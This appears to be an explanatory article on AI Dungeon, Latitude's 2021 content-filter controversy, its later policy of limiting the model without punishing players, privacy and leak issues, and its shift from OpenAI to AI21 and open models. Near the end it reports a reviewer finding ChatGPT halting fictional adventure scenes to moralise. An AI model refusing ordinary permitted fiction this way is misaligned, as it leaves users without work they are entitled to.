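# Nick Walton and Latitude: AI Dungeon's revised moderation policy and its move away from OpenAI

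## AI Dungeon, OpenAI and the filter of April 2021

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game from Latitude, a company in Utah. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of its input, writes the story in response to whatever the player types, so there is no fixed plot. Nick Walton built the first version as a student in 2019 and later became Latitude's chief executive. In April 2021 the company added a filter to stop the game from producing sexual content involving children, and its staff read private stories that the filter had flagged. Many players were furious, and over the following months Latitude stopped reading flagged private stories, rewrote its rules for private play and began moving from OpenAI, whose models it rented, to other suppliers.

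### How a turn of the game works

The player picks a setting, such as fantasy or a zombie apocalypse, gets a short opening passage, and can then type anything. In an interview with Utah Business, Walton gave the example of walking up to a dragon, handing it a pastry and opening a bakery with it. The software adds the player's line to the story so far and sends the text to the model, which writes the next few sentences. The player responds, and the exchange continues for as long as the player likes.

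The model keeps no separate record of characters or places and works only from the text in each request. Posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), Walton put this at roughly the last 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). He added that Latitude trimmed unfinished sentences from the output and disabled certain tokens, partly for safety. *2019*, an essay on the game's history from 50 Years of Text Games, describes how players can edit, undo or regenerate a passage they dislike, and pin facts that the software then includes in every request.

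Latitude cannot check AI Dungeon's stories in advance, because the player and the model write them together during play. Walton told Utah Business that the developer of a traditional game starts with nothing and programs each possibility, whereas with AI "you start out with everything possible" and have to work out how to add constraints. The shared writing became awkward once Latitude started punishing players for the content of stories that the model had partly written.

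### From student project to company

Walton was studying computer science at Brigham Young University when he entered a hackathon, a short programming contest, in spring 2019. He had recently taken up Dungeons & Dragons, a tabletop game in which a dungeon master decides what happens after each player's move, and he wanted a machine to do that job. He built the game with GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, which was then a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. The version he released that April offered a menu of actions, also written by the model, and much of the output made little sense. According to 50 Years of Text Games, the game drew a few thousand players and Walton left for a summer internship.

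In November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 117 million in the version Walton had used. He put the larger model into the game and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of texts) using interactive stories scraped from the website ChooseYourStory. He also replaced the menu with a box for free text.

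The relaunch in December was a success, but it cost more than Walton's university could afford. Each new session copied five gigabytes of data between servers, which cost 30 or 40 cents, and within three days the bill had reached $50,000. Walton took the game offline, worked with fans to share the files directly between users' computers, and founded Latitude with his brother Alan to build a version that could charge subscribers. The game had 100,000 players within a week and more than a million by February 2020. Later that year, it had over two million monthly users and Latitude had twelve full-time developers, according to TechBuzz News' *A Wizard, a Gamer, and a Robot Walk Into A Tavern*.

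### The GPT-3 arrangement

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, in mid-2020, and Walton and Latitude got early access to it, as Publishers Weekly (2020) reported. That summer Latitude began offering paying subscribers a GPT-3 model called Dragon. Walton wrote on AI Dungeon's blog that the release followed several weeks of work with OpenAI, including fine-tuning on the game's data. Latitude also moved the free model, Griffin, to a smaller version of GPT-3. In August Walton wrote that "basically the entire game runs on GPT-3."

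Besides improving the stories, the move to GPT-3 made Latitude dependent on OpenAI. Anyone could download GPT-2 and run it, but OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and rented out access. Alan Walton told TechBuzz News that no consumer hardware could have run the new versions anyway. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, an unsigned help page from 2023, Latitude called OpenAI its exclusive provider of language models in this period, so it had no other supplier if OpenAI withdrew access.

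Latitude seems to have enjoyed looser terms than most OpenAI customers, though the evidence is indirect and includes no comparison of their contracts. AI Dungeon's subscribers were typing whatever they liked into GPT-3 while it was still in a private test. Latitude's help page also describes OpenAI's own filters as something the company would have had to adopt in 2021, which implies that the game had been running without them. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the game gave "unfettered access" to the technology, but that is too strong. Walton explained in August 2020 that the older GPT-2 produced the first continuation of a player's custom opening, to stop people using the game as a back door to OpenAI's service.

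### Who raised the alarm

Latitude knew by early 2021 that AI Dungeon could produce sexual content. A safe mode, on by default, kept stories mild, but the Utah Business reporter switched it off and encountered explicit material the first time she played. Walton told her in February that the company had not expected this and was working on it. He also said Latitude would rather give users ways to avoid content they did not want than clamp down.

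Accounts differ on who first acted against stories that sexually depicted children. According to Latitude's help page, the company learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories and then opened talks with OpenAI about safety. Press reports say OpenAI acted first. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, which relies on Tom Simonite's reporting for Wired, says a new monitoring system revealed the stories and OpenAI asked Latitude to take immediate action. TechSpot (2021) also reported that the request came from OpenAI, and Utah Business wrote that Latitude acted after OpenAI's team shared its concerns.

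The press reports are closer to the events, but they are not independent, since Techdirt and TechSpot both rely on Wired. Latitude published its version about two years later, when it had changed suppliers and had some interest in appearing to have taken the initiative. The two accounts could both be true. Latitude was describing stories that players had published on its site, while Techdirt was describing OpenAI's checks on what players and the game were writing, so each company may have found the problem separately. The accounts agree that OpenAI wanted something done fast, which was the point that mattered most to players.

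The sources also disagree on a smaller point, whether OpenAI changed its rules. Latitude wrote that OpenAI changed its content policy at this point to prohibit the material, whereas Utah Business described the stories as violating OpenAI's existing terms. Latitude did not object to the prohibition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Wired that some moderation decisions are difficult but that this one was not. He called the material "not the future for AI that any of us want."

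Latitude says OpenAI then gave it a choice between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. A security researcher who got into AI Dungeon's data that spring estimated that about half the stories were labeled NSFW ("not safe for work"), so adopting OpenAI's filter would have taken away much of the game for a large share of its players. Latitude built its own. "The risk of getting shut down was real," the company wrote. Only Latitude has described the ultimatum this way; Altman's statement discussed the content but didn't mention a deadline.

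### The test filter, the bans and the reading of stories

Latitude began testing the filter on 26 April 2021 without telling players. Some of them started getting the error message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and, with no explanation, began guessing at the cause. In a blog post the next day, quoted in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, the company admitted that it "did not communicate this test to the Community in advance." The post defined the prohibited material as sexual content involving minors, including fantasy characters.

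Latitude also promised to "continue to support other NSFW content, including consensual adult content, violence, and profanity." Some players did not believe this would last. One wrote on Discord, the chat service where much of the community gathered, that almost everyone could accept a ban on underage content, but it was hard to invest in a product whose enforcement might keep expanding.

Besides blocking flagged passages, the first version of the system could ban accounts automatically, and Latitude later admitted that it had banned some players by mistake. Staff also read flagged text, including text from private stories. In the April post, Latitude said it did this to improve the detection model, enforce its policies and comply with the law. In the later help page, it added that it had to review stories by hand to stay within OpenAI's rules.

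Latitude explained on Discord that moderators would stop reading if a flag looked wrong, but that if it looked right they "may look at the user's other stories" for signs of prohibited use. Walton made the practice sound narrower when he spoke to Vice. He said people looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that violated the terms of service, and that a Latitude developer then checked that the automated systems were accurate and that the offending content was gone.

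These two descriptions are not quite consistent. A reviewer cannot tell whether a flagged story breaks the rules without reading some of it, so a reviewer could also read a harmless story flagged by mistake, at least until noticing the mistake.

Players' posts suggest that the filter flagged many stories by mistake. In the best-known case, it flagged a player's story when a character turned on an "8-year-old laptop." Another player told Vice that the system had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, right after a swear word. In the same player's story about a mother, the filter would not let the model mention her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. Techdirt described the filter as a keyword blocklist, and such errors are to be expected from software that matches words with little regard for context. Walton told Vice that these flags were errors and that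 the company was working on a way for players to report them.

Vice also found screenshots of passages that the filter clearly should have blocked but didn't. Screen Rant (2021) was less critical after trying the game, judging that the filter mostly worked and that false flags seemed to be the exception. Neither outlet had an error rate, and players are far more likely to post screenshots of absurd blocks than of sessions without problems, so it is hard to estimate how often the filter made mistakes. Latitude later called the filter rushed and poorly executed, and wrote that even players who understood OpenAI's policy had trouble creating stories.

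### Errors and privacy

Angry players deliberately drove down AI Dungeon's rating on the Google Play store. It had once been as high as 4.8 out of 5, but about three weeks after the filter appeared it was 2.6, according to Utah Business. The drop is better evidence of how players felt about Latitude than of how well the game worked. The volunteers who ran an unofficial Discord server effectively closed it for a while so that they could sleep. NovelAI, a new competitor that planned to use an openly released model outside OpenAI's control, went from no members on its own server to more than 6,000 in a few days, before it had a product to test.

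Most of these players were not defending the prohibited material, and those who spoke to Vice accepted that Latitude had a duty to moderate. They objected to how it had done so, and tended to combine two complaints.

One objection was that the filter made errors, which interrupted innocent stories and could lead to a player losing their account. This was more unfair when the model had written the offending passage itself. Players had reported the game turning ordinary scenes sexual without any prompting, and Latitude later acknowledged that unsafe text in the training data had got some people banned for words they never wrote. *The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023), an academic paper, criticises the policy for pushing all the responsibility onto users for text that Latitude's system had helped to write.

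The other complaint was about privacy, and it would have applied even if the filter had never made a mistake. Players had treated their unpublished adventures as private. One, who had used the game to work through childhood sexual abuse, compared learning that staff might be reading to finding a hidden camera in the bedroom. That same week, the security researcher published a report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, showing that a flaw in the game had exposed everything players typed. ActuIA put the database at nearly 50 million adventures. In late May, Latitude learned that a contractor working for an OpenAI vendor had posted excerpts from players' stories online, as the company recounts in AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*.

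The complaints were linked, because each false flag could expose another private story to staff, but they called for different remedies. A more accurate filter would not have flagged the ballerina or the laptop, but Latitude's staff would still have read whatever it caught. Ending human review, as Latitude did that August, would keep staff from reading private stories, but the software could still block a mother's goodbye to her children.

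## Private stories: limits on the model in place of penalties for players

In August 2021, by its own account, Latitude stopped having people read flagged private stories. In mid-August it also announced a new arrangement with OpenAI to reduce mistaken blocks. Techdirt reported that when a player's text set off OpenAI's filter, Latitude would now send the request to one of its own models, so that the player could continue "without broader filters that go beyond Latitude's content policies." The company acknowledged that its own models would be slower.

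Techdirt expected the change to limit account suspensions, which suggests that Latitude was still suspending accounts at the time. Latitude later stopped suspending players over private play, under a policy it calls the Walls Approach. Software limits what the model can write, and the company does not flag, review or punish the player.

Latitude introduced the policy in a blog post, *Our Shift to the Walls Approach*, probably in 2021 or 2022. On AI Dungeon's help page about OpenAI and filters, the company wrote that it had published the post "last year." The page's 2023 copyright line suggests that the post appeared in 2022, but the text may be older than that line. Latitude ended AI Dungeon's page on the Taskup leak with the same paragraph and referred there to August 2022 as recent. It may therefore have written both pages in late 2022, in which case "last year" would mean 2021.

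### A turn under the Walls Approach

Latitude explains the process in *How does content moderation work?*, a page of the game's online guidebook. When a player types, for example, that her character pushes open a tavern door, Latitude's software decrypts the parts of her story that the model needs and sends them to the model, which writes several possible replies. A filter enforces one fixed limit on the model by rejecting any reply that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. If any replies pass, the player sees one of them. Otherwise, she sees a message that explains what happened and offers ways to continue.

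Nobody at Latitude reviews the case, and the player is not flagged, suspended or banned. In April 2021, a match could stop the story and send it to staff for review, and the player could lose her account. Now she loses one draft of a reply, or at worst one turn.

The company also says that unpublished, single-player content is "never moderated," although a filter checks the model's replies. Latitude seems to use "moderation" to mean action against a player or a story, which would make the promise consistent with the filter. The promise doesn't cover dealings with other players, which fall under the game's Community Guidelines.

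It is less clear whether the filter also checks what the player types. Latitude usually describes the filter as a limit on what the model writes, but it says in *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* that players may trigger the filter "depending on their input." This may only mean that some inputs lead the model towards prohibited replies.

Research on other AI products suggests that the message to the player matters. According to the University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads*, fiction writers complained about blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories, and the explanations were often too generic to help users fix the problem. One user became afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings and stopped using the tool. AI Dungeon's players had a similar experience in April 2021, when the error message gave no reason. A message that gives the cause and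 carries no threat should remove much of that fear. It can't help when the filter replaces one reply with another, because the player can't tell that the filter has steered her story.

### The safety level

The fixed limit applies to everyone, but players can set a stricter one for themselves. AI Dungeon used to offer a single Safe Mode, and players complained that uncomfortable material got through even when it was on. Latitude admitted in *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* that it had not handled this problem well. It turned to Hive, a company whose software scores text and images for safety.

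The player chooses Safe, Moderate or Mature, which Latitude compares to the American film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. The game sends the model's output to Hive, which scores it. If the output does not meet the player's threshold, the game shows a different reply or tells the player there was a problem. Hive also scores images and some of the text for scenarios, the starting points that players write for adventures.

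This setting gives players the kind of control that Walton favoured before the filter existed. In February 2021 he told Utah Business, for *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*, that Latitude did not intend to police what happened in players' stories. A player who finds the Safe level too cautious can change it in the settings, but nobody can switch off the fixed limit, so mistakes there are more serious.

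However, Safe is the default, so new players are likely to see more blocks than the fixed limit alone would cause, and may blame the wrong filter. Latitude does not explain whether it also uses Hive's score to enforce the fixed limit or uses separate software.

### What the fixed limit covers

Latitude's descriptions of the fixed limit do not all agree. The wording about content that "promotes or glorifies" the sexual exploitation of children also appears in Latitude's *What content is not allowed on AI Dungeon?*. *What triggers the AI filter?* adds content "suggesting" it, as do Latitude's rules for published work. The extra word could matter to the player who used the game to work through childhood abuse. A story that depicts abuse to condemn it neither promotes nor glorifies it, but a filter that also covers suggestion might still block it.

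Latitude's wording is much broader elsewhere. *What is Private, Unlisted, and Published Content?* says the filter "stops extremist content," which most readers would take to include political violence, and perhaps a villain's speech in favour of it. *What’s the difference between Published, Unlisted, and Private Visibility?*, which seems to be an older version of the same page, says the filter is meant to catch "any content that may go against our Community Guidelines," even in unpublished adventures. Taken literally, that would apply the rules for shared work to private play, although the newer page says private content does not have to follow them.

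The limit may have narrowed over time, since the page with the broadest wording has a 2023 copyright line and the pages with the narrow wording have later ones. But that would not explain the phrase about extremist content, which is on a page with a 2024 copyright line, the same year as two of the narrow descriptions. Careless drafting probably explains at least some of the difference. The narrow wording is probably the better guide, since Latitude uses it on the page devoted to this question, which has a 2026 copyright line. Latitude also applies the Walls Approach, in the same narrow terms, to the private and unlisted worlds and mods (modifications) that people make for personal use. Even so, the company calls this subject the filter's "only intended trigger," which leaves open the possibility that other content could trigger it unintentionally.

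### False positives across several replies

The filter blocks fewer innocent turns when it has several replies to choose from, but how many fewer depends on why it makes mistakes. Latitude gives no error rates on its help pages, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects 10% of harmless replies, and the model writes three replies for each turn. If the errors are independent, the chance that the filter rejects all three and the player loses the turn is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

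The errors are unlikely to be independent, because all three replies continue the same story. If a player has just mentioned an 8-year-old laptop, each reply may well mention it again. Suppose that one turn in ten contains a phrase like this, and that the filter rejects every reply on those turns and none on the others. It still wrongly rejects 10% of replies, but it now blocks 10% of turns, a hundred times as many as if the errors were independent.

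The truth would probably lie between these extremes. If the filter rejects 82% of replies on turns with the misleading phrase and 2% on the rest, it still rejects 10% on average, and it blocks about 5.5% of turns (0.1 × 0.82³ + 0.9 × 0.02³). Extra replies help much more with random errors than with an innocent phrase that the filter regularly flags by mistake. They would have done little for the player whose story was about a mother if every reply mentioned the children.

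The same design also makes it easier for prohibited text to get through. Suppose a player is trying to get such text, all three replies contain it, and the filter misses 10% of prohibited replies. If the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the three passes is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% for a single reply. Latitude could compensate by making the filter stricter, since the spare replies would let it reject more harmless ones.

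### Why Latitude put the limit on the model

After changing its main supplier, Latitude explained its reasons for the revised policy on AI Dungeon's help page about OpenAI and filters. It agreed with players that having staff read their adventures was an invasion of privacy, and it regretted the automatic bans, some of which had hit people who had done nothing wrong. Its account of the training data also casts doubt on punishing players at all for what appeared in their stories.

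The model was trained on OpenAI's data for the base model and Latitude's own fine-tuning set. Community members found unsafe material in Latitude's set. The company removed the material and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's base model had also been trained on unsafe data. Latitude did not control the base model, which kept producing prohibited passages, and some players lost their accounts over text they had not written.

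Such mistakes were likely because each request repeats earlier parts of the story, so a filter that checks requests also checks the model's words along with the player's. An anonymous commenter under Techdirt's article claimed that players got automatic bans for sending the model's own text back to it. That is weak evidence, but it fits how the game handles text.

The claim about OpenAI's data comes only from Latitude, and it shifts some of the blame to a former supplier. It is plausible, though, and in the same passage Latitude admits that it should have screened its own data better. Whichever company's data was worse, the case for limiting the model holds, because if a model can produce prohibited text unprompted, finding that text in a story is poor evidence against the player. A filter on the model's replies can block the text without anyone having to decide who was responsible.

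This argument is much weaker when a player types the prohibited material in plain words, since the player clearly wrote it. In that case, Latitude's reason for not acting against the player has to be privacy.

### Players who keep trying

An obvious objection is that Latitude has given up on identifying persistent abusers. Staff no longer look through a flagged player's other stories, and a player who repeatedly tries and fails to get prohibited content only sees a message each time. The policy has no penalty to deter these attempts, and no staff member is in a position to notice if a player's stories point to a danger to a real child.

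Latitude can also no longer use flagged text to improve the detection model. If nobody reads what the filter rejects, its mistakes are harder to find, and the company has to rely on players to report them.

The help pages contain no direct reply to this objection. Walton told Vice in April 2021 that every technology company faced a "tension between user freedom and community safety," but he was defending human review at the time. The closest thing to an answer is Latitude's distinction between private and shared work. Anything a player publishes is subject to the Community Guidelines, so the company still moderates material that other people can see. Moderating published work addresses the concern that other players might come across the material, but it does not identify someone who keeps it private.

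As a compromise, software could count rejections and suspend an account only after a large number, without anyone reading the stories. One false positive would then not get a player suspended, but a filter that wrongly flags a phrase once will probably flag it again. The player with the story about a mother could have collected rejections as fast as someone seeking prohibited content, and only a person reading her story could have told the two apart.

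The April 2021 filter was so crude that Latitude could hardly have pursued repeat offenders fairly without some human review. This defence is less convincing if the filter has improved as much as the company says. Latitude wrote in 2023 that players "rarely have issues with our filters." If that is right, a long run of rejections would be much better evidence of intent, and privacy would be almost the only reason to ignore it.

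### How private the stories are

Latitude sometimes overstates how private its players' stories are. On both versions of its page about private and published content, the company writes that private stories are encrypted on the server and that "even Latitude staff cannot see them." But *How does AI Dungeon encrypt player data?* explains that Latitude keeps the encryption keys on the server as well. The company therefore has the technical means to read the stories, even if it gives very few employees access to the keys. Latitude is more accurate when it says that the team "does not read" unpublished content, though this is a promise about staff behavior that players have to take on trust.

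A more basic limit of encryption is that the model can't process encrypted text. On every turn, the software has to decrypt part of the story and pass it to the model. If another company runs the model, that company receives readable text too.

The Taskup leak of May 2021 showed the risk when a contractor posted about 100 story excerpts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The contractor had been labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. According to AI Dungeon's page on the incident, the data included AI Dungeon text shared without Latitude's knowledge or permission, and one player may have typed real names and locations into a story. Encrypting Latitude's stored copies would not have prevented the leak, because the text had already left its servers in readable form.

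Some similar services keep the encryption key on the player's device. Latitude decided against this because players who forgot their passwords would permanently lose all their stories, which it says would have happened to thousands of people. Local keys would also have made it harder to use one account on several devices. The company considered the extra security minimal, since the text has to reach the model in readable form anyway.

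The model receives only a limited amount of text on each turn. A key kept on the player's device would not protect that text, but it could protect the rest of the player's stories from staff or from an intruder on Latitude's servers. Players learned why this matters in spring 2021, when a security researcher got into the game's data. Latitude has said that it may offer local keys to players who understand the risks.

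Latitude says staff read private text with the player's agreement in two cases: when the player gives permission during a support request, and when the player sends feedback through the "Improve the AI" feature and includes the current prompt. The prompt is the text sent to the model, so it can contain much more of the story than the sentence the player is complaining about. In 2023 Latitude also described its collection of data for models as anonymous and opt-in, but removing the account name does not make a story anonymous if the player has put real people in it.

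Hive also handles story text, because the game sends it the model's replies, which can easily repeat private details the player has typed. Latitude says that it evaluated Hive's product and terms of service, and that Hive does not store the text, look at it or train models on it, and deletes each request immediately after processing. Players have no practical way to check what happens to the text.

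## The change of suppliers: from OpenAI to AI21's Jurassic and other models

OpenAI's models wrote nearly all of AI Dungeon's text from mid-2020 until late 2021, so OpenAI received most of what players typed. Latitude then replaced OpenAI in stages, mainly with AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells access to its Jurassic language models. OpenAI's content rules, prices and handling of players' data all gave Latitude reasons to leave, but the evidence that they motivated the move is stronger for some than for others. The break was only partial, and by October 2023 new subscribers were getting an OpenAI model by default.

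### How Griffin and Dragon changed models

OpenAI and Latitude had started on good terms. OpenAI used AI Dungeon in its marketing as an example of what its technology could do, as Tom Simonite reported in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

Latitude took its first step away from OpenAI in August 2021, when it began sending text that set off OpenAI's filter to another model. The Verge's *AI Dungeon's creator Latitude launches new Voyage game platform*, published that December, described this as a deal that followed months of work on filters that kept blocking harmless fiction. (Latitude launched a different platform, also called Voyage, in 2026.) OpenAI's GPT-3 still wrote everything else, so a story could switch to the other, slower model and back. The software resends recent passages each turn, so if OpenAI's filter checked the whole request, one violent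 passage could have kept a story on the slower model for several turns.

Griffin, the free model, changed next. In a roadmap, Latitude listed a "New Griffin" among the updates of the past few months. It was a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to download. Latitude's *What is Griffin?* calls it one of the game's "more unexpected models" and warns that players may have to retry or edit more often. The roadmap has no date, but its reference to "a rollercoaster of a year" suggests that Latitude wrote it near the end of 2021. Latitude had not yet launched a new Dragon, the subscribers' model.

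That new model came from AI21, which released Jurassic-1 in August 2021. The largest version, Jumbo, had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. According to AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022), Latitude booked a call just after Jurassic-1 came out, tried a prototype and then gave players an early version. Latitude later moved to Grande, which had 17 billion parameters. By 2023, Dragon ran on a successor of the same size, Jurassic-2 Mid, according to Latitude's *What is Dragon?* An August 2023 update was meant to reduce clichés and repetition, and did 5–10% better than the existing version in blind tests, according to Latitude's *AI Versions and Updates*.

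The date of the main switch is slightly uncertain. Walton told CNBC in 2023 that it had happened by the end of 2021. But The Verge, which interviewed him in mid-December 2021, still described AI Dungeon as an OpenAI game, and the roadmap listed the new Dragon as upcoming. The Verge article is not fully reliable on technical details, since it describes the free version as running on GPT-2, which Latitude had replaced in 2020. Most likely, subscribers moved to Jurassic around the turn of the year and Walton was rounding the date.

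### Whether the privacy policy came first

Latitude stopped having people read flagged private stories in August 2021, when OpenAI was still its main supplier, so leaving OpenAI can't have caused that decision. This is a little surprising, because Latitude says OpenAI's rules had required it to read the stories. OpenAI may have relaxed the requirement as part of the new arrangement, since flagged text would no longer go to its model, but neither company has confirmed this.

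It is less clear whether Latitude changed suppliers before or after announcing the rest of the Walls Approach, its policy of limiting the model without punishing the player, because the announcement came at some point in 2021 or 2022. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's help page on OpenAI and filters that it banned or flagged players to comply with OpenAI's content policy. Under those terms, Latitude would have found it hard to keep a promise never to suspend anyone over private play, so the change of supplier may have made the full policy possible even though it didn't prompt the first step.

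Latitude approached AI21 at about the time it ended human review. The simplest explanation is that that spring's dispute led to both decisions and neither caused the other.

### Content rules

AI21's case study puts content rules first among the problems Latitude needed to solve. It claims that OpenAI's "policy of non-violence" restricted quests, swords and fights, and that a role-playing adventure was impossible without them. It quotes Ryan Seamons, Latitude's vice-president of product, as wanting a partner who "understands the nuances of the creative use case."

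AI21 published this to sell its models, and the part about swords is exaggerated. Players had been fighting with swords on GPT-3 for a year, and in April 2021 Latitude promised to keep allowing violence in the game. The description fits OpenAI's filter much better. Latitude had refused to adopt that filter in the spring, but the filter was evidently checking players' text by August, since some of that text was being rerouted.

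The rerouting also weakens content rules as a reason for leaving, because it let players continue scenes that OpenAI's filter rejected. Replies were still slower on those turns, and Latitude knew that OpenAI could change its mind. The Verge noted that OpenAI approved GPT-3 projects one by one and expected each to follow its guidelines. Suman Kanuganti, the founder of another AI startup, described the general danger to CNBC: "If they cut access, you're gone." Latitude had believed it was close to losing access in April 2021.

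In the remarks that The Verge printed, Walton talked about how Latitude would build its games in future and did not blame the content rules, though the reporter discussed them at length. He said Latitude would add more structure around the models, and that "most of our models will probably be ones that we host ourselves." Some would be open models, which lagged behind OpenAI's at the time, though he did not expect the gap to last long. A company that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't need a supplier's approval for each story, so the plan would have eased the problem whether or not that was its purpose.

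AI21 also had usage rules. Its *Responsible use* prohibits illegal content, including sexual material involving children, as well as harassment, the promotion of self-harm and the "glorification of violent events." It has no general ban on sex between adults or on fictional violence, the two subjects that made OpenAI's filter unsuitable for AI Dungeon. The phrase about violent events probably refers to real attacks, since it appears next to misinformation and incitement, though a strict reader could apply it to a triumphant battle scene.

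AI21 also required applications with more than 100 users a month to let users report harmful text, and every request had to include at least 60 characters that the user had not written. The company could suspend customers that broke the rules.

These guidelines may not be the ones Latitude agreed to in 2021. The page is undated, but a copy of *Responsible use* is dated August 2024. It allows customers to launch applications without further approval, whereas AI21 Labs said at the 2021 launch that it reviewed every application for a custom model by hand. Latitude would probably have needed AI21's permission, as it had needed OpenAI's.

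So Latitude seems to have exchanged a strict supplier for a milder one. AI21's rules and Latitude's own still prohibited the material at the center of the 2021 dispute. Latitude could also still lose access. AI21 Labs' *AI21 Studio Terms of Service* (2023) allow AI21 to end a contract at 30 days' notice without giving a reason, although a large customer might negotiate better terms. Latitude's main protection was having several suppliers, and according to its help page, the game no longer depends on any one of them.

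### Cost

In an interview for a March 2023 CNBC article, which Newsio republished, Walton estimated that at the peak in 2021 Latitude was spending nearly $200,000 a month on OpenAI's software and Amazon's cloud servers combined. "We joked that we had human employees and we had AI employees," he said, adding that the two cost about the same. Some of the bill came from marketers using the game to write promotional copy. After Latitude switched to AI21's cheaper software and added open models, its AI bills fell below $100,000 a month.

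These figures are rough. A Latitude spokesperson told CNBC that the company had paid about half a cent per call on "a couple million requests per day." Two million calls at that price would cost $10,000 a day, or about $300,000 a month, more than Walton's estimate for OpenAI and Amazon combined. The spokesperson may have been rounding up or describing the busiest days.

The higher figure in the before-and-after comparison includes Amazon's servers, but the lower one may not. Latitude may also have had fewer stories to pay for if many of the players who were angry in spring 2021 left. Its bills probably fell a good deal, but we can't attribute the whole drop to AI21's prices.

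Much of the saving probably came from using a smaller model. AI21 says experiments showed that the game didn't need a model with 178 billion parameters. Grande had about a tenth as many, so it needed less computation for each word, which made it cheaper and faster. Latitude spent part of the saving on a system called Hydra, which generated several replies and picked the best. AI21 claims that this brought the quality close to that of larger models, but the case study includes no test results.

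OpenAI also sold access to smaller models, so Latitude could have cut its bill without leaving. AI21 says that its Grande model wrote better than one of these, GPT-3 Curie. That would explain why Latitude didn't switch to a smaller OpenAI model, but AI21 was comparing its own product with a competitor's.

Latitude's bills peaked in the same year as the dispute over the filter, so the timing doesn't show whether cost or content rules led it to change suppliers. Walton's first-hand account of the cost is more direct than anything he said about OpenAI's rules, but CNBC was writing about the price of AI and presumably asked him about that. AI21's study lists both problems. The order of events also suggests that both mattered. Latitude began with a Jurassic model as large as GPT-3, so price was probably not its only concern, but it later moved to a much smaller one to reduce the cost.

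### The contractor leak

OpenAI's handling of players' text gave Latitude another reason to leave. On 27 May 2021, Latitude learned that excerpts from players' stories were on 4chan. It traced them to Taskup, a company it had never used, and asked OpenAI for an explanation. OpenAI found that its data-labelling vendor had passed work to Taskup, and that a single contractor there was responsible.

The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify one player, though nobody published it, according to AI Dungeon's page on the incident. OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the vendor.

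Latitude now says it was a mistake not to tell players about the leak promptly. Its lawyers had advised it to report the leak first to every relevant authority under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Latitude later decided that the wait was unnecessary and stopped working with those lawyers. It also blames OpenAI, which it says had to approve all of Latitude's communications at the time and took longer than Latitude wanted. If so, OpenAI influenced when players learned of a leak from its own supply chain. But only Latitude has described the approval rule, and its lawyers' advice would have delayed the news anyway.

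When an intruder got into its servers in August 2022, Latitude says it informed players immediately, and Walton answered questions on Discord.

The leak gave Latitude good reason to distrust OpenAI, but it is harder to show that the leak led to the switch. Latitude stayed with OpenAI for at least another six months. On its help pages, Latitude mentions the new main supplier and stricter data protection together, but does not say that one was the reason for the other.

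Moving to AI21 would not have solved the problem by itself, either. AI21's standard 2023 terms gave it a perpetual right to use customers' content to improve its services and let it pass that content to subcontractors. Latitude says it now demands stricter protection from its suppliers, so its contract with AI21 may have been stricter than the standard terms. A more dependable remedy, which Walton had described to The Verge, was for Latitude to run the models itself and send the text to fewer companies.

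### OpenAI's models return as options

In early 2023 OpenAI cut its price to a fifth of a cent for about 750 words of output. Latitude's spokesperson told CNBC that this was "a huge change we're excited to see," and by that autumn AI Dungeon offered ChatGPT. In October, according to Latitude's *Product Updates*, ChatGPT replaced Dragon as the default model for new subscribers, so they again started on OpenAI's technology, less than two years after the switch to AI21.

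In 2021 a dispute with OpenAI had threatened every story in the game, but by 2023 the company's limits affected only one of the models players could choose. The same notes describe fixes to stop players from combining ChatGPT with the Mature safety setting, so anyone who wanted Mature had to pick another model.

In his 2024 GiN review, *Improvements to AI Dungeon Help It Master the Art of Storytelling*, John Breeden thought ChatGPT told a more consistent story than Dragon but found it hopeless for adventure. When he wanted to burn down a goblin village, it would stop the action to lecture him about the sanctity of life, and he wrote that even a kiss might set it off. Breeden was writing for laughs, and he was only one reviewer, but he had found a kind of limit that Latitude could not remove by changing its own filter settings, because OpenAI had trained the model itself to decline such scenes.

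Breeden preferred two new open models, Mixtral and MythoMax, which were at least as consistent and did not moralise. Latitude introduced them as experiments in December 2023 and made them permanent in January 2024, when Mixtral also replaced ChatGPT as the model that free players could sample. In February, Latitude added OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for its two highest subscription levels, calling it the most capable model in the game. That spring, Latitude's *About our Premium AI Models* listed AI21's Dragon, Mixtral and OpenAI's ChatGPT as options for subscribers.

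### The models of 2026

By June 2026, neither OpenAI nor AI21 appeared in Latitude's list of models, *AI Models and their Differences*. The list included models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the Chinese GLM family, Google's Gemma, and Hermes, which is a version of Meta's Llama that Nous Research had trained further. It does not fully rule out the old suppliers, because two "Dynamic" options switched between models that Latitude did not name.

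Latitude fine-tuned many of the others with a collaborator, Gryphe Padar. Latitude's *About Our Free AI Models*, from 2025, introduces Wayfarer Small, which Latitude built on an open model from the French company Mistral to write stories in which "failure is always possible." A second version followed, along with Muse for relationships between characters, Hearthfire for quiet everyday scenes and several larger models. Wayfarer is close to the opposite of the ChatGPT that Breeden encountered. Latitude advises players who want a gentler story to add words such as "nonviolent" to the instructions, but warns that this may not work.

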